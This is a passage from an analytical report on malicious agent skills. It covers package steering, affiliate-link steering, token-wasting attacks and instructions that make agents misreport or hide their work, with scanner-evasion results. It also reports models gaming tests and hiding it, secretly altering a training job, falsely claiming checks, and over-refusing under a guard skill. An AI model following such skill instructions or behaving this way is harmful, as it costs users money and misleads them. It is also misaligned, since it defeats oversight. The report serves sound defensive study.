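With the unmodified skill, the Qwen models named a non-existent package of any kind in at most 3.7% of answers, a rate far smaller than the steering effect. The smaller general-purpose models named non-existent packages more often, and Phi-4-mini reached 32.4% on one set of requests.

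Within the Qwen family, the largest model was the easiest to steer, perhaps because it follows instructions best. The effect also extended to requests about other kinds of software. When the researchers developed passages around scientific computing and web development packages, the two larger Qwen models chose the attacker's package every time.

Models offered some accidental resistance when the attacker's package name was a near-misspelling of the real one. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B never used the misspelt package when it was recommended outright, probably because the model treated the name as a typo and corrected it. The researchers' method overcame this correction in 74.2% of answers.

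The high rates come with a large qualification. To see how far a model could be pushed, the researchers developed the passages with no reward for looking innocent and switched off a check that would have penalised naming the package in plain text. In a further test, they made the passage less and less explicit. The rate stayed high while the name was present or lightly disguised, then fell to 0% once they removed it or obscured it heavily. In this experiment, the attacker therefore had to put the name in the skill, where a careful reader could find it. Recognising it as suspicious is harder, because honest coding skills also recommend packages and a newly registered package has no bad reputation.

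The test conditions also differed from those of a real coding agent. All five models were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Each wrote a single answer, so it could not try installing the package and discover a problem. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 30 requests for each Qwen model, but when Liu, Hsu and colleagues repeated one experiment several times, the rate varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 6.5 points. It is still unknown whether Codex or Claude Code would behave similarly.

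The researchers submitted the skills to eight scanning set-ups. Three did not use a language model to judge the text; two of these found nothing and one reported a low risk. One of the four LLM-based or agent-based tools flagged the skills, and so did the only sandbox. After the researchers revised one skill in response, the LLM-based tool no longer flagged it and the sandbox downgraded it from malicious to suspicious. The revised skill still steered the model in 65.5% of answers.

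In this scenario the attacker's package eventually delivers malware, which a security tool may recognise after installation. But a publisher could use the same steering method to promote a harmless package that sells a paid service, and there would then be no malware to find.

Paired runs can detect steering towards an unusual product with far fewer runs than it takes to detect a small loss of quality. If the honest version of a skill never leads the agent to choose a certain package and a dishonest version does so 60% of the time, ten runs of the dishonest version will almost certainly reveal the steering. Steering towards a popular product is harder to prove. If the agent would recommend a well-known broker in 40% of answers anyway and the skill raises that to 50%, a tester needs nearly 400 runs with the skill and as many without it.

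### Money-radar: an adviser that used affiliate links

During a survey of skills between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found one on the public registry ClawHub, called money-radar, that steered the agent's output. Its stated purpose was to advise people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on overseas financial products, and to compare brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and services for sending money abroad.

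Each time the user asked a financial question, the skill made the agent first download a list of products from a website the publisher had chosen. The list held about 60 products in eight categories, and each product had an affiliate link. Such a link identifies who referred the customer, so the referrer can collect a commission. SKILL.md contained an instruction to always use those links. The agent then presented the recommendation as its own advice.

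Ordinary affiliate fraud usually intercepts a customer who has already decided where to go. Money-radar could influence the decision, because the user had asked the agent which product to choose. The publisher could also change the product list at any time without releasing a new version of the skill. A reviewer might find sensible products on it one week, and the publisher could replace them the next with whichever paid the highest commission.

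Money-radar did have a malware indicator, because the website had appeared in earlier paste-jacking campaigns, in which a web page secretly changes what a visitor copies so that they paste a harmful command. A reputation list that included the site could have flagged the skill, but according to Unit 42, money-radar passed the detection tools in use at the time. OpenClaw deleted the skill and banned the publisher's account after the researchers reported it.

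The scheme would have steered users the same way without a suspect website. The publisher could have kept the list on a new domain with no history, or written the links into SKILL.md and given up the ability to change them later. In either case, a reputation list would have had nothing to match.

The harm to users is harder to establish. Unit 42 showed how the skill produced its recommendations, but did not compare them with an honest adviser's or report how many people followed them. An affiliate link can also lead to a good product at the normal price. Unit 42's account leaves unclear whether the listing page mentioned commissions. If it did not, money-radar is a clear case of steering, since users asked for a comparison and received a list that the publisher was paid to promote.

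## Instructions that waste tokens

A skill can also make the agent's output cost several times as much while leaving it correct and impartial. For example, a user who asks for meeting minutes gets good ones, and the only sign of a problem is a larger bill or a monthly allowance that runs out early.

### How a skill raises the cost

A skill can make the agent write more, for example a long report where a short answer would do. It can also make the agent call more tools, often to recheck correct work, or load reference material the task doesn't need. All of this can look like thoroughness, and an honest skill may ask for some of it.

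Extra steps cost more than their number suggests, because the agent resends the conversation so far at every step. Suppose the first step sends c tokens and each later step sends g tokens more than the one before. Over n steps, the total input is:

total input = n × c + g × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

If c is 10,000 and g is 1,000, a 20-step task uses 390,000 input tokens and a 40-step task uses 1,180,000, about three times as many.

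Ordinary agents already use most of their tokens on rereading. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding problems. Solving one of these problems took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest cost at every stage was rereading earlier context, even though the provider discounts those tokens steeply. In the more expensive runs of a problem, agents also tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly, with little or no gain in accuracy.

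### Token amplification

The usual measure of this harm is token amplification:

token amplification = tokens used with the malicious skill ÷ tokens used with the honest version on the same task

An amplification of 1 means no change, and 1.5 means 50% more tokens. The count normally includes both input and output tokens. The bill may rise by a different factor because some tokens cost more than others.

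A single pair of runs gives an unreliable measure of amplification. Bai and colleagues found that across four runs of the same problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. A tester could therefore measure an amplification of 2 by chance. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), results varied enough that even with ten runs per version of a task, a difference of around 10% on one task could be noise.

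### SkillBloat

*SKILLBLOAT* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) presents a system that rewrites legitimate skills to use as many tokens as possible while the agent still completes the task. The paper assumes an attacker who controls a skill's text and any scripts packaged with it, and wants only to run up the cost.

They took 50 real skills from an existing benchmark, each paired with one task, in fields ranging from software engineering to biomedical analysis. They tested every pair in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with two models in each. For each pair and model, the procedure was:

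1. The agent did the task three times with the honest skill. The average token count served as the baseline.
2. GPT-5.5 rewrote the skill in 15 ways, each adding a different kind of work, and the agent ran each version once.
3. Starting from the version that used the most tokens, GPT-5.5 wrote five more, drawing on the results of the earlier runs. The agent ran each of these once too.
4. Zheng and Chen reported the highest amplification among the 20 attempts.

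The scripts in the rewritten skills only produced long reports and made no network connections, so a security tool would find no hostile address or credential theft in them.

| Agent and model | Mean best amplification | Median | Maximum | Tasks completed, honest skill | Tasks completed, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.3 | 4.9 | 71.6 | 76% | 80% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 21.5 | 90% | 92% |
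| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.1 | 6.1 | 75.9 | 86% | 92% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 26.4 | 94% | 88% |

The highest figure, 75.86, came from a single task with GPT-5.4 Mini. The stronger model wasted fewer tokens in both agents, perhaps because it was less likely to follow pointless instructions, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

In one simple task, the user asked Codex with GPT-5.5 to sort the experiences in a meditation log under four Sanskrit principles of consciousness. With the honest skill, the agent ran three commands and returned a short table, using 38,410 tokens at an estimated cost of $0.21. With the most wasteful version of the skill, it ran 28 commands and made ten file edits, repeatedly checking and revising reports that the user had not requested. That run used 1,013,561 tokens at an estimated cost of $5.41.

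Zheng and Chen based these estimates on prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, only about 14,000 of the million tokens can have been output. The rest were input, presumably mostly context the agent had already read. The estimates include no discount for repeated text.

The estimated cost of running all 50 tasks with GPT-5.5 rose from $133.34 to $464.31, about 3.5 times as much. This is well below the mean amplification of 6.0. The mean counts every task equally, while the total depends mostly on the expensive tasks, so the largest ratios probably came from cheap ones. For a similar mix of work, 3.5 is the better estimate of how much a user's total cost would grow.

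The attack did not clearly stop agents from completing their tasks. With GPT-5.5, the completion rate fell from 94% to 88%, but that is a difference of three tasks out of 50, which chance could easily produce. The rate rose with the other three models. Overall, the agents completed 173 of 200 tasks with the honest skills and 176 with the malicious ones.

These completion figures are less certain than the token counts because a language model, GLM-5, judged whether each task was complete. It was given the agent's final response, the results of automated checks and evidence from the files the agent had produced, and was instructed to prefer concrete evidence such as output files. Wasteful runs tend to leave more files behind, so GLM-5 may have overestimated how often agents completed tasks with the malicious skills.

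### What a typical attack would show

Every amplification figure in the table compares the highest of 20 attempts with the average of three honest runs. Even harmless rewrites would seem to increase token use under this method, because the highest of 20 varying numbers is usually well above their average. If runs vary about as much as they typically did for Bai and colleagues, the highest of 20 harmless runs would be around 1.8 times the baseline. Chance can therefore explain part, but not most, of a reported fourfold or sixfold amplification.

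In Zheng and Chen's comparisons, the mean best amplification across the four models was 5.8 after the first 15 attempts. Five more rewrites without feedback from earlier runs raised it to 7.2, and five with feedback raised it to 7.7. About three-quarters of the gain from 5.8 to 7.7 therefore came from making more attempts and keeping the best.

Another of their tests suggests that the effect is mostly real. They reran ten of the final skills unchanged, with three new inputs for each, such as a different source document. Amplification averaged 92% of its original level. Nobody had selected these new runs for their high token use, so amplification would have fallen much further if the original results had been mostly luck. The test covered only GLM-5, and the new inputs were for the same kind of task.

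A publisher on a public registry can tune a skill to its advertised purpose but does not know which model each user will run. The medians in the table, 4.0 to 6.1, are a better guide than the means, which a few extreme tasks raise. The medians are based on best attempts, so a single attempt on a typical task would probably give a lower figure.

In *Convergent Detour Hijacking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an attack without choosing the best run for each task. Their malicious skill consists only of text and is presented as a coordinator for a group of related skills. The agent loads it alongside the legitimate skills, uses some of them for unnecessary checks, and then returns to the user's task. The researchers fixed the wording in advance and ran 491 new tasks on OpenClaw with six models, with and without the skill.

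The agent loaded the malicious skill in 78.0% to 96.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Among those tasks, when the agent finished both with and without the skill, the skill raised token use by an average of 49.6% to 80.8%. When the agent did two related tasks in one session, the increase ranged from 36.5% to 107.1%. Four people judged completion, and the rates with and without the skill differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Slowness was not a reliable sign of the attack, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about 50% more tokens with the skill but finished about 10% sooner on average.

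Even these increases may overstate the attack's effect. In a separate test on 89 tasks, the full attack raised token use by 57.9%. Liu and colleagues also tested a version with a less attractive description, which the agent loaded in only three of the tasks. Its instructions could hardly have affected the average, yet token use was 29.1% higher than without the skill. Either the extra entry in the list of skills changed how the agent worked, or the two sets of runs differed for an unrelated reason. If the runs differed for an unrelated reason, the attack caused only about half of the reported increase.

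The attack also worked less often on tasks from outside the project. Three experienced OpenClaw users wrote 30 tasks, and the agent loaded the malicious skill in ten of them. Those ten used 45.3% more tokens. If the skill had no effect on the other 20, the average increase across all 30 was about 15%.

How much a typical attack adds to costs therefore depends on how well the publisher can predict the work. A skill that the publisher has tuned to a narrow job could plausibly multiply costs several times, while one written to apply to many kinds of work may add well under 100%.

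### Clawdrain and the cost of failure

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a different design on OpenClaw in March 2026. The attacker publishes a malicious replacement for a useful skill, in this case one that fetches the latest BBC headline. When the user makes an ordinary request, the skill first makes the agent go through a "verification" in several stages. The agent has to produce a long sequence unrelated to the headline, and if the sequence contains errors, the skill rejects it and makes the agent repair it. The user is then supposed to get the correct headline.

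The first experiments used one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the total context that each version consumed:

| Version | Length of sequence | Context tokens | Amplification | Correct headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest skill | none | 28,000 | 1 | yes |
| Mildest attack | 50 | 125,000 | 4.5 | yes |
| Middle setting | 1,000 | 190,000 | 6.8 | yes |
| Strongest attack | 2,000 | 249,000 | 8.9 | no |

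Dong and colleagues put the mildest attack at about 6 times, but their token counts give 4.5. They report one figure per setting for a single request, so the results show that the attack is possible but not how large its effect usually is. A revised version of the paper adds DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a range of 2 to 16 times.

At the middle setting, the agent got the sequence wrong twice. On its third attempt, it wrote a one-line program to generate it, which cut the output for that step from about 1,000 tokens to about 30. An earlier study reported amplification of 65 to 658 times in a simulator where the agent could call only the malicious tool. The figures for Clawdrain are much lower, partly because an agent with ordinary tools could find a shortcut.

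At the strongest setting, the agent concluded that the skill's verification was faulty and gave up on it. It then tried the honest skill, searched the web for other sources, stopped stuck processes and tried the original service again. After more than 11 minutes it still had no headline, and it had used more tokens than in either successful attack. Counting only attacks in which the agent completes the task would therefore miss some of those that use the most tokens.

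### Spending caps and the work they cut off

A user or platform can limit the tokens or money an agent may use. Zheng and Chen reran the most wasteful version of each skill and stopped the agent once it had written twice as many tokens as it did with the honest skill. Average amplification fell to between 1.24 and 1.39, but the agents completed only 48% of tasks with GLM-5, 62% with GLM-4.7-Flash, 64% with GPT-5.5 and 68% with GPT-5.4 Mini. The cap saved most of the wasted money, but many users would have paid for an unfinished task.

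This experiment measured what a cap does to an agent that is already wasting tokens, not how many legitimate tasks the same cap would interrupt. Legitimate skills can also raise costs considerably. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) tested 31 public web development skills with four models and compared the results with having no skill. Token use rose by 72% to 91% with three of the models and by 394% with the fourth, though the last figure is inflated because early failures had made that model's runs without a skill use unusually few tokens. The extra tokens did not improve results on average, as the share of tasks that passed within two attempts fell by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Judged by the bill alone, these ordinary skills would look much like *Convergent Detour Hijacking*.

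A skill that uses many tokens may still help. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without an honest skill on 49 software tasks. The skill multiplied token use by 1.91 on average, while the average pass rate hardly changed. On the ten tasks where the agent had done moderately well without a skill, the pass rate rose by 3.6 points and token use was multiplied by 2.77 on average. With so few tasks and one run of each version, the gain is uncertain. If it is real, a cap at twice the usual token use would cut off work on some of the tasks where a skill is most useful.

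Choosing the right cap is also difficult. Zheng and Chen could set precise caps because they had already run the same tasks with the honest skill. A user starting a new task has no such baseline, and asking the agent for an estimate helps only a little. When Bai and colleagues had agents predict their own token use, the predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were consistently too low. A cap based on such predictions would stop a lot of honest work.

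A trial run gives a better estimate of how many tokens a task should use. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), one run costing 11 cents predicted the token use of later runs of the same task, with different descriptions and settings, to within about 36%. Without a trial run, the typical error was 161%. The trial has to leave out the suspect skill, or the baseline will include the tokens that skill wastes.

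Caps work best against the largest attacks. A $1 limit on the meditation task would have been more than enough for the benign run and would have prevented more than four-fifths of the $5.41 bill. A 50% to 80% increase is harder to stop, because a cap high enough for legitimate work will usually allow it. Dong and colleagues propose a separate token budget for each skill, which would help show which one uses too many tokens. These budgets would be less informative in an attack like *Convergent Detour Hijacking*, where benign skills do much of the extra work.

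An agent that reaches its limit could also pause and ask the user whether to continue. The user could then question the cost or let a legitimate task finish. This doesn't help when an agent works overnight and nobody is there to answer. OpenClaw users have reported badly configured automations that used 5.7 million tokens overnight, with no malicious skill involved. Users need a hard limit for unattended work, even though it will sometimes stop a legitimate task early.

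## Instructions to misreport the work or hide something from the user

When a bill looks too high or a file contains errors, the user can ask the agent what it did. But a malicious publisher can write the skill so that the agent reports checks it never ran or leaves out the extra work that raised the bill.

### False statements, silence and hidden text

The publisher of a dishonest skill for writing minutes could keep its faults from coming to light in three ways:

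- **Misreporting.** The agent skips the comparison with the attendance list, then writes that it checked every name.
- **Silence.** The agent sends the transcript to a paid service at the user's expense and never mentions the charge. Everything it does say is true.
- **Hidden text.** The publisher puts an instruction in a comment that a web page does not display, or writes it in invisible characters. The model reads it, but a person looking at the page does not see it.

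A tester can check for misreporting by comparing the agent's statements with the record of its actions. If the agent says nothing, there is no statement to compare, so the tester has to decide what the user would have wanted to know. A reviewer can find hidden text in the skill's files without running the agent. A skill can use any of these methods without the others. For example, SKILL.md may openly tell the agent not to mention a charge, and a comment may contain only an honest publisher's maintenance notes.

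### How concealment prolongs the other harms

The total harm to a user depends on the harm per task and on how many tasks the agent does before the user notices. If the chance of noticing is the same for every task, the average number of tasks is:

tasks until the user notices = 1 ÷ chance of noticing per task

If a user has a 20% chance of spotting the errors in each set of minutes, the skill lasts five meetings on average. If a false claim that the agent checked the names lowers that chance to 5%, the skill lasts 20 meetings on average. The user ends up with four times as many bad sets of minutes, even though each set is no worse than before.

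Misreporting mainly helps hide poor work, because users have less reason to repeat a check that they think the agent has done. Saying nothing works better for hiding steered recommendations and wasted tokens. A user who doesn't know that a publisher earns commission has little reason to compare its recommendations with anyone else's, and a bill usually shows how many tokens the agent used but not whether the task needed them. Hidden text also affects other users, because if a reviewer misses the instruction, the skill stays in the registry and people keep installing it.

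### Concealment in real malicious skills

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues examined concealment in the 157 skills they had confirmed as malicious. Two researchers compared each skill's behaviour in a sandbox with its public documentation. They recorded a "shadow feature" when both independently judged that nobody could infer a capability from the documentation. They found at least one shadow feature in 115 of the skills (73.2%).

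Undocumented network addresses made up 47.2% of the shadow features. Another 18.4% were behaviours that started only under certain conditions, 11.0% were disguised code, and 6.7% were instructions in comments or markup. The rest included silent changes to files and covert logging. Hidden text was therefore a small part of the concealment, and in most cases the publisher had left something out of the documentation.

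Liu and colleagues also sorted the skills into three levels of sophistication. Shadow features appeared in 0% of the basic skills, 86.1% of the intermediate ones and 100% of the advanced ones. The researchers take this as evidence that more sophisticated attackers conceal more, but most of the pattern comes from how they defined the levels. Basic skills had to have no shadow features and advanced skills had to have at least one, so those figures could only be 0% and 100%. The definitions also inflate the 86.1%, because any skill that had a shadow feature but fell short of the advanced level counted as intermediate.

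A fair test would grade the skills on something other than shadow features, such as the number of ways they attack the user, and then count the shadow features in each grade. The overall 73.2% figure does not depend on the levels, although more than half of the 157 skills came from one publisher who reused a template.

Liu and colleagues counted 20 secrecy instructions and four instructions to operate silently among the techniques for controlling an agent. One email skill made the agent blind-copy the attacker and told it not to ask the user's permission or mention the copy in conversation. A skill for the messaging service Slack barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

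Some publishers hid an attack by mislabelling it. One copied a legitimate presentation skill almost exactly and added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. The publisher did not need to tell the agent to hide the upload, because an agent that faithfully described its steps would have told the user that it had made a backup.

Guo and colleagues describe a skill containing a script that rewrote the agent's standing instructions so that the agent always gave the same reply and never explained itself. The user would have seen that reply no matter what the agent had done.

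The instructions in these examples mostly hide theft or remote control, partly because the researchers were looking for such attacks. A publisher could use the same wording to hide a commission or a wasteful loop. The examples show that publishers already use concealment instructions, but not how often they do so in skills that cause only behavioural harm.

### Whether agents warn the user

A publisher needs to instruct an agent to hide something only if the agent would otherwise tell the user. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do, using 263 risky skills selected from two public marketplaces. Of these, 139 were plainly malicious. The other 124 were "contextually risky", meaning that their actions, such as sending internal documents to an outside service, could be legitimate if the user had authorised them.

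The researchers paired each skill with a harmless request and files that included fake credentials. The agent worked in a sandbox with local substitutes for outside services, and it could always complete the request without the dangerous step. The researchers also gave the agent a standing instruction to put the user's goal above the skill's instructions and not to treat a third-party skill as a trusted authority. Many ordinary users give no such warning, so the test conditions favoured the agents.

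After each run, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini judged three things separately:

1. Did the agent attempt the dangerous action, even if the sandbox blocked it?
2. Did the agent recognise or disclose the risk?
3. Did the agent complete the user's task?

The study tested each skill once with each of 15 combinations of model and harness. The last two columns below come from adding or dividing the published percentages.

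| Harness and model | Attempted the dangerous action | Recognised the risk | Completed the task safely | Dangerous runs with no recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 39% | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex | 24% | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 19% | 76% | 81% | 86% |
| Codex, DeepSeek V3.2 | 33% | 42% | 59% | 93% |
| Codex, GLM 5.1 | 19% | 68% | 71% | 82% |
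| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 20% | 42% | 92% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 44% | 49% | 86% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 48% | 56% | 87% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 80% | 41% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 78% | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 43% | 64% | 90% |
| Claude Code, Kimi K2.6 | 30% | 57% | 56% | 79% |
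| Claude Code, GLM 5.1 | 21% | 75% | 72% | 71% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 52% | 61% | 78% |

The last column matters most for concealment. Across all combinations, about 85% of the runs with a dangerous action contained no sign that the agent had recognised the risk. Even the agents that recognised most risks overall usually said nothing about the risk when they took the dangerous action. A publisher would therefore often gain little from telling the agent to keep quiet, because the agent had noticed nothing to report.

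Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the most risks but completed the fewest tasks safely, because in 38% of runs it gave a warning and abandoned the task. In 5% to 28% of runs, depending on the combination, the agent completed the task safely but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong with the skill, so the user would have no reason to remove it.

On average, agents recognised the risk in 62.9% of runs with the plainly malicious skills and 51.4% with the contextually risky ones. They did worst on "control-plane hijacking", where a skill covertly changes how the agent makes decisions, for instance by suppressing warnings or forcing it to use a particular tool. In this category, which is the closest to behavioural harm, agents attempted the dangerous action in 49.7% of runs and recognised the risk in 19.0%. The published percentages are consistent with there being only 13 such skills, so another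 sample could give quite different figures.

The recognition figures probably overstate how many warnings reached the user, because the judge counted any explicit recognition in the record of the run. It also counted warnings that came after the damage. The recognition label was also less reliable than the one for dangerous actions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rejudged a sample of the runs, it agreed with the original judge on dangerous actions in 89.0% of cases and on recognition in 79.8%.

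Agents disclosed more when they had clearer instructions to do so. The researchers wrote a "guard skill" based on the benchmark's own risk categories and tested it with four models. Recognition rose by 29 to 41 percentage points when the agent loaded the guard first, but by only 7 to 8 points when the agent could choose whether to load it. On 40 harmless skills, however, agents that had loaded the guard blocked or refused an average of 22.5% of tasks unnecessarily.

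### What the user can see

Even when an agent gives no warning, a user may notice something odd in its activity. Dong and colleagues, whose Clawdrain attack puts the agent through a needless "verification", distinguish three ways of using an agent:

- **A full chat view** shows the agent's tool calls and their results. The user can see the same script run again and again.
- **A summarised view** in a terminal shows brief progress messages. Clawdrain's instructions made the agent display harmless messages such as "Thinking" in place of the details of its tool calls.
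- **An unattended run** on a schedule shows the user nothing while it happens. The activity remains in logs and usage records, if anyone reads them.

The publisher can partly control what the user reads in the summarised view. In the full view, a user is more likely to notice extra work, such as 20 unnecessary commands, than a skipped check, which produces no command.

Dong and colleagues propose a score for how well an attack stays out of sight:

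stealth = C ÷ (1 + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄)

C is 1 if the user gets the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The four Δ terms are the relative increases in model calls, calls to the skill's script, repairs and running time over an honest run. Each w ranges from 0 to 1 and represents how visible that increase is in a given interface. A score near 1 means the user has little to notice.

With all activity visible to the user (each w set to 1), one attack on DeepSeek V4 Flash that added six model calls and about 24 seconds scored 0.181. An attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro that added nine model calls and about 56 seconds scored 0.081. If the same attacks ran unattended and the user saw none of this activity, each w would be 0 and both attacks would score 1.

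The formula helps organise the problem but doesn't measure what people notice. Dong and colleagues chose the weights and had no users watch the runs. They also switched off scheduled runs to avoid unexpected bills, so the claim about unattended use is inferred from how the interface works and wasn't tested. Some attacks would be noticeable anyway. In the strongest attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the user would have received a recovery warning and no correct answer.

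### Honest reasons for silence

An instruction not to mention something is weak evidence of malice on its own, because honest publishers have many reasons to include one. A customer service skill should keep internal notes out of its replies to customers, and a quiz skill should not reveal the answers. A skill for overnight work may tell the agent not to ask questions, because nobody is awake to answer them and the agent would otherwise stop and wait.

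Liu and colleagues argue that comparing a skill's documentation with its behaviour is the most effective way to detect malicious skills, partly because "benign developers have no reason to hide functionality". But honest developers also leave functionality out of the documentation by accident, which is how Wu, Li and Liu explained most of the mismatches they found in OpenClaw's registry. Liu and colleagues recorded shadow features only for malicious skills, so their 73.2% can't be compared with a rate for honest ones.

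That missing figure makes a large difference. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills, of which 200 are malicious, and 73% of the malicious skills have an undocumented capability. If just 5% of the honest skills also have one, a search for undocumented capabilities will return 146 malicious skills and 4,990 honest ones, so fewer than 3% of the results will be malicious.

The wording of an instruction may not distinguish honest skills from dishonest ones either. Two email skills could both tell the agent to add a blind-copy address and not to mention it each time, with instructions that differ only in the address. The honest skill uses the address of the user's own archive and explains the archiving on its listing page, while the dishonest one uses the publisher's address and doesn't disclose it there.

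The difference is whether the user, if told, would probably have objected, checked the work or stopped the agent. Charges, commissions and data sent elsewhere meet that test. A clear statement on the listing page can make later silence acceptable, as it does for the archiving skill.

A publisher who wants short answers has no reason to stop the agent from giving details when the user asks directly. An instruction to deny the extra work, or to give a false reason for it, is much harder to explain innocently.

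Instructions not to ask permission are harder to judge, since unattended work can require them. The reviewer has to look at what the agent may do without asking, because renaming files in a folder the user chose is much less risky than sending email to a stranger. The Slack skill's ban on questions might have been harmless in another skill.

### Misreporting without a malicious skill

Agents also give false accounts of their work when nobody has told them to, so it is hard to tell whether a skill caused any particular false statement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. *Why do models task game* examines a range of models for a related tendency, which includes falsely claiming that a task is fully complete.

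Models sometimes hide things as well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the model exploited flaws in the test setup, obtained solutions it was not meant to see, and then tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered a training job, let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly.

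If such an agent had a third-party skill installed, a user might well blame the skill. The tester therefore needs paired runs with an honest version. Let p₁ be the share of runs with a false claim when the agent uses the suspect skill, and p₀ the share when it uses the honest version. If the suspect skill never prevents a false claim that the agent would otherwise have made, then:

share of false claims due to the skill = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

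Suppose the agent falsely claims to have checked the names in 60% of runs with the suspect minutes skill and 10% with the honest version. The skill is responsible for about 83% of the false claims made in its runs, and around ten runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 15% and 10%, the skill would be responsible for only a third of them, and the tester would need nearly 700 runs of each version. In both cases, the tester couldn't tell from a single false claim whether the skill had caused it.

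Liu, Hui and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for dangerous actions, testing three models with and without the risky skills. In the contextually risky tasks, Gemini 3 Flash attempted a dangerous action in 25.0% of runs without a skill and 47.6% with one. By the same formula, the skills accounted for just under half of the dangerous runs. For the plainly malicious skills, the rate rose from 5.8% to 40.3%, so the skills accounted for about 86%. The published comparison does not cover how often the agents disclosed what they had done.

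The result also depends on what the tester counts as deception. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the rate of covert actions in one test fell from 57% to 2.1% after the researchers adopted a stricter definition. A tester comparing two versions of a skill has to choose one definition beforehand and apply it to both.

A skill written in good faith can also make false claims more common. If its report template includes the line "All names checked", perhaps meant as a reminder to do the work, the agent may copy the line even if it hasn't checked the names. A tester could replace the line with a space for the result of each check and repeat the runs. If false claims become much rarer, the template was largely responsible, but that doesn't show that the publisher meant to deceive anyone.

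## What has been found in public skill registries

Researchers, including Zheng and Chen, have built skills that steer agents towards a chosen product and skills that waste tokens. Investigators have found steering and secrecy instructions in public registries, but there appears to be no published case of a registry skill designed to waste tokens or covertly lower the quality of the work. Nobody knows how common these skills are, because the large surveys covered other attacks.

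### What the large surveys could detect

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues began with two sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, that index skills stored on GitHub. They collected the skills in January 2026 and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Skills left | What a skill needed to reach this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 98,380 | A listing on either site |
| Pattern search | 4,287 | Code or text matching at least one of 14 suspicious patterns |
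| Sandbox run | 762 | At least one of four runtime signs |
| Human review | 157 | Two researchers independently judging it malicious |

The runtime signs were stolen test credentials, unexpected network traffic, disguised code and raised privileges. A meeting-minutes skill that wastes tokens or leaves out decisions would show none of these, so the sandbox stage would have removed it from the list of suspected skills even if the pattern search had flagged a phrase in it. A skill like money-radar might have stayed on the list, because it downloaded its product list from an outside website.

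Liu and colleagues regard their count of 157 malicious skills as a lower bound, even for the attacks they were looking for. Each sandbox run stopped after 60 seconds, so they later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. In 93.2% of these, they found triggers that had not fired in time, such as code that waits for a certain date or only runs on certain machines. If that rate held for all 4,130 and every such skill were malicious, the total would be about 4,000. A skill with one plausible but harmful sentence would probably have been among the 94,093 that matched no pattern, which the review did not cover.

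Attackers in this sample already relied heavily on text. Of the 632 vulnerabilities labelled in the 157 skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in code files. But attackers mostly used the text for conventional attacks, and 110 of the skills contained instructions to download and run outside code but none to override the agent's other instructions.

Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. A small language model selected the five passages in each skill to which it gave the most attention, and a larger model judged whether any of them was malicious. Two of the researchers then reviewed 359 flagged skills in full. They classified 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive security tools and 27 as harmless, and could not agree on the other 121.

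Of the 131 malicious skills, 49 made little effort to hide their purpose. The other 82 posed as ordinary tools, and the researchers sorted them by main goal:

| Main goal | Skills |
|---|---|
| Stealing credentials and other secrets | 35 |
| Installing malicious software | 34 |
| Disabling the sandbox or safety controls | 4 |
| Monitoring the user's conversations | 4 |
| Connecting the agent to an attacker's server | 3 |
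| Planting further hidden instructions | 2 |

None of the goals is to degrade the agent's work, steer its advice or waste tokens. This is weak evidence that such skills are absent, because the larger model was screening for malicious instructions and might well have let through an instruction to check everything twice. In a laboratory test with known attacks, the same setup detected only 11 of 21 malicious skills.

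Classifying each skill by a single goal can also hide a second kind of harm. One of the 82, a stock-analysis tool, sent all its requests through a server the attacker controlled. Etteib and colleagues classified it as credential theft, but the attacker could also have changed the agent's advice by altering the market data on its way back.

### Skills that change how the agent works

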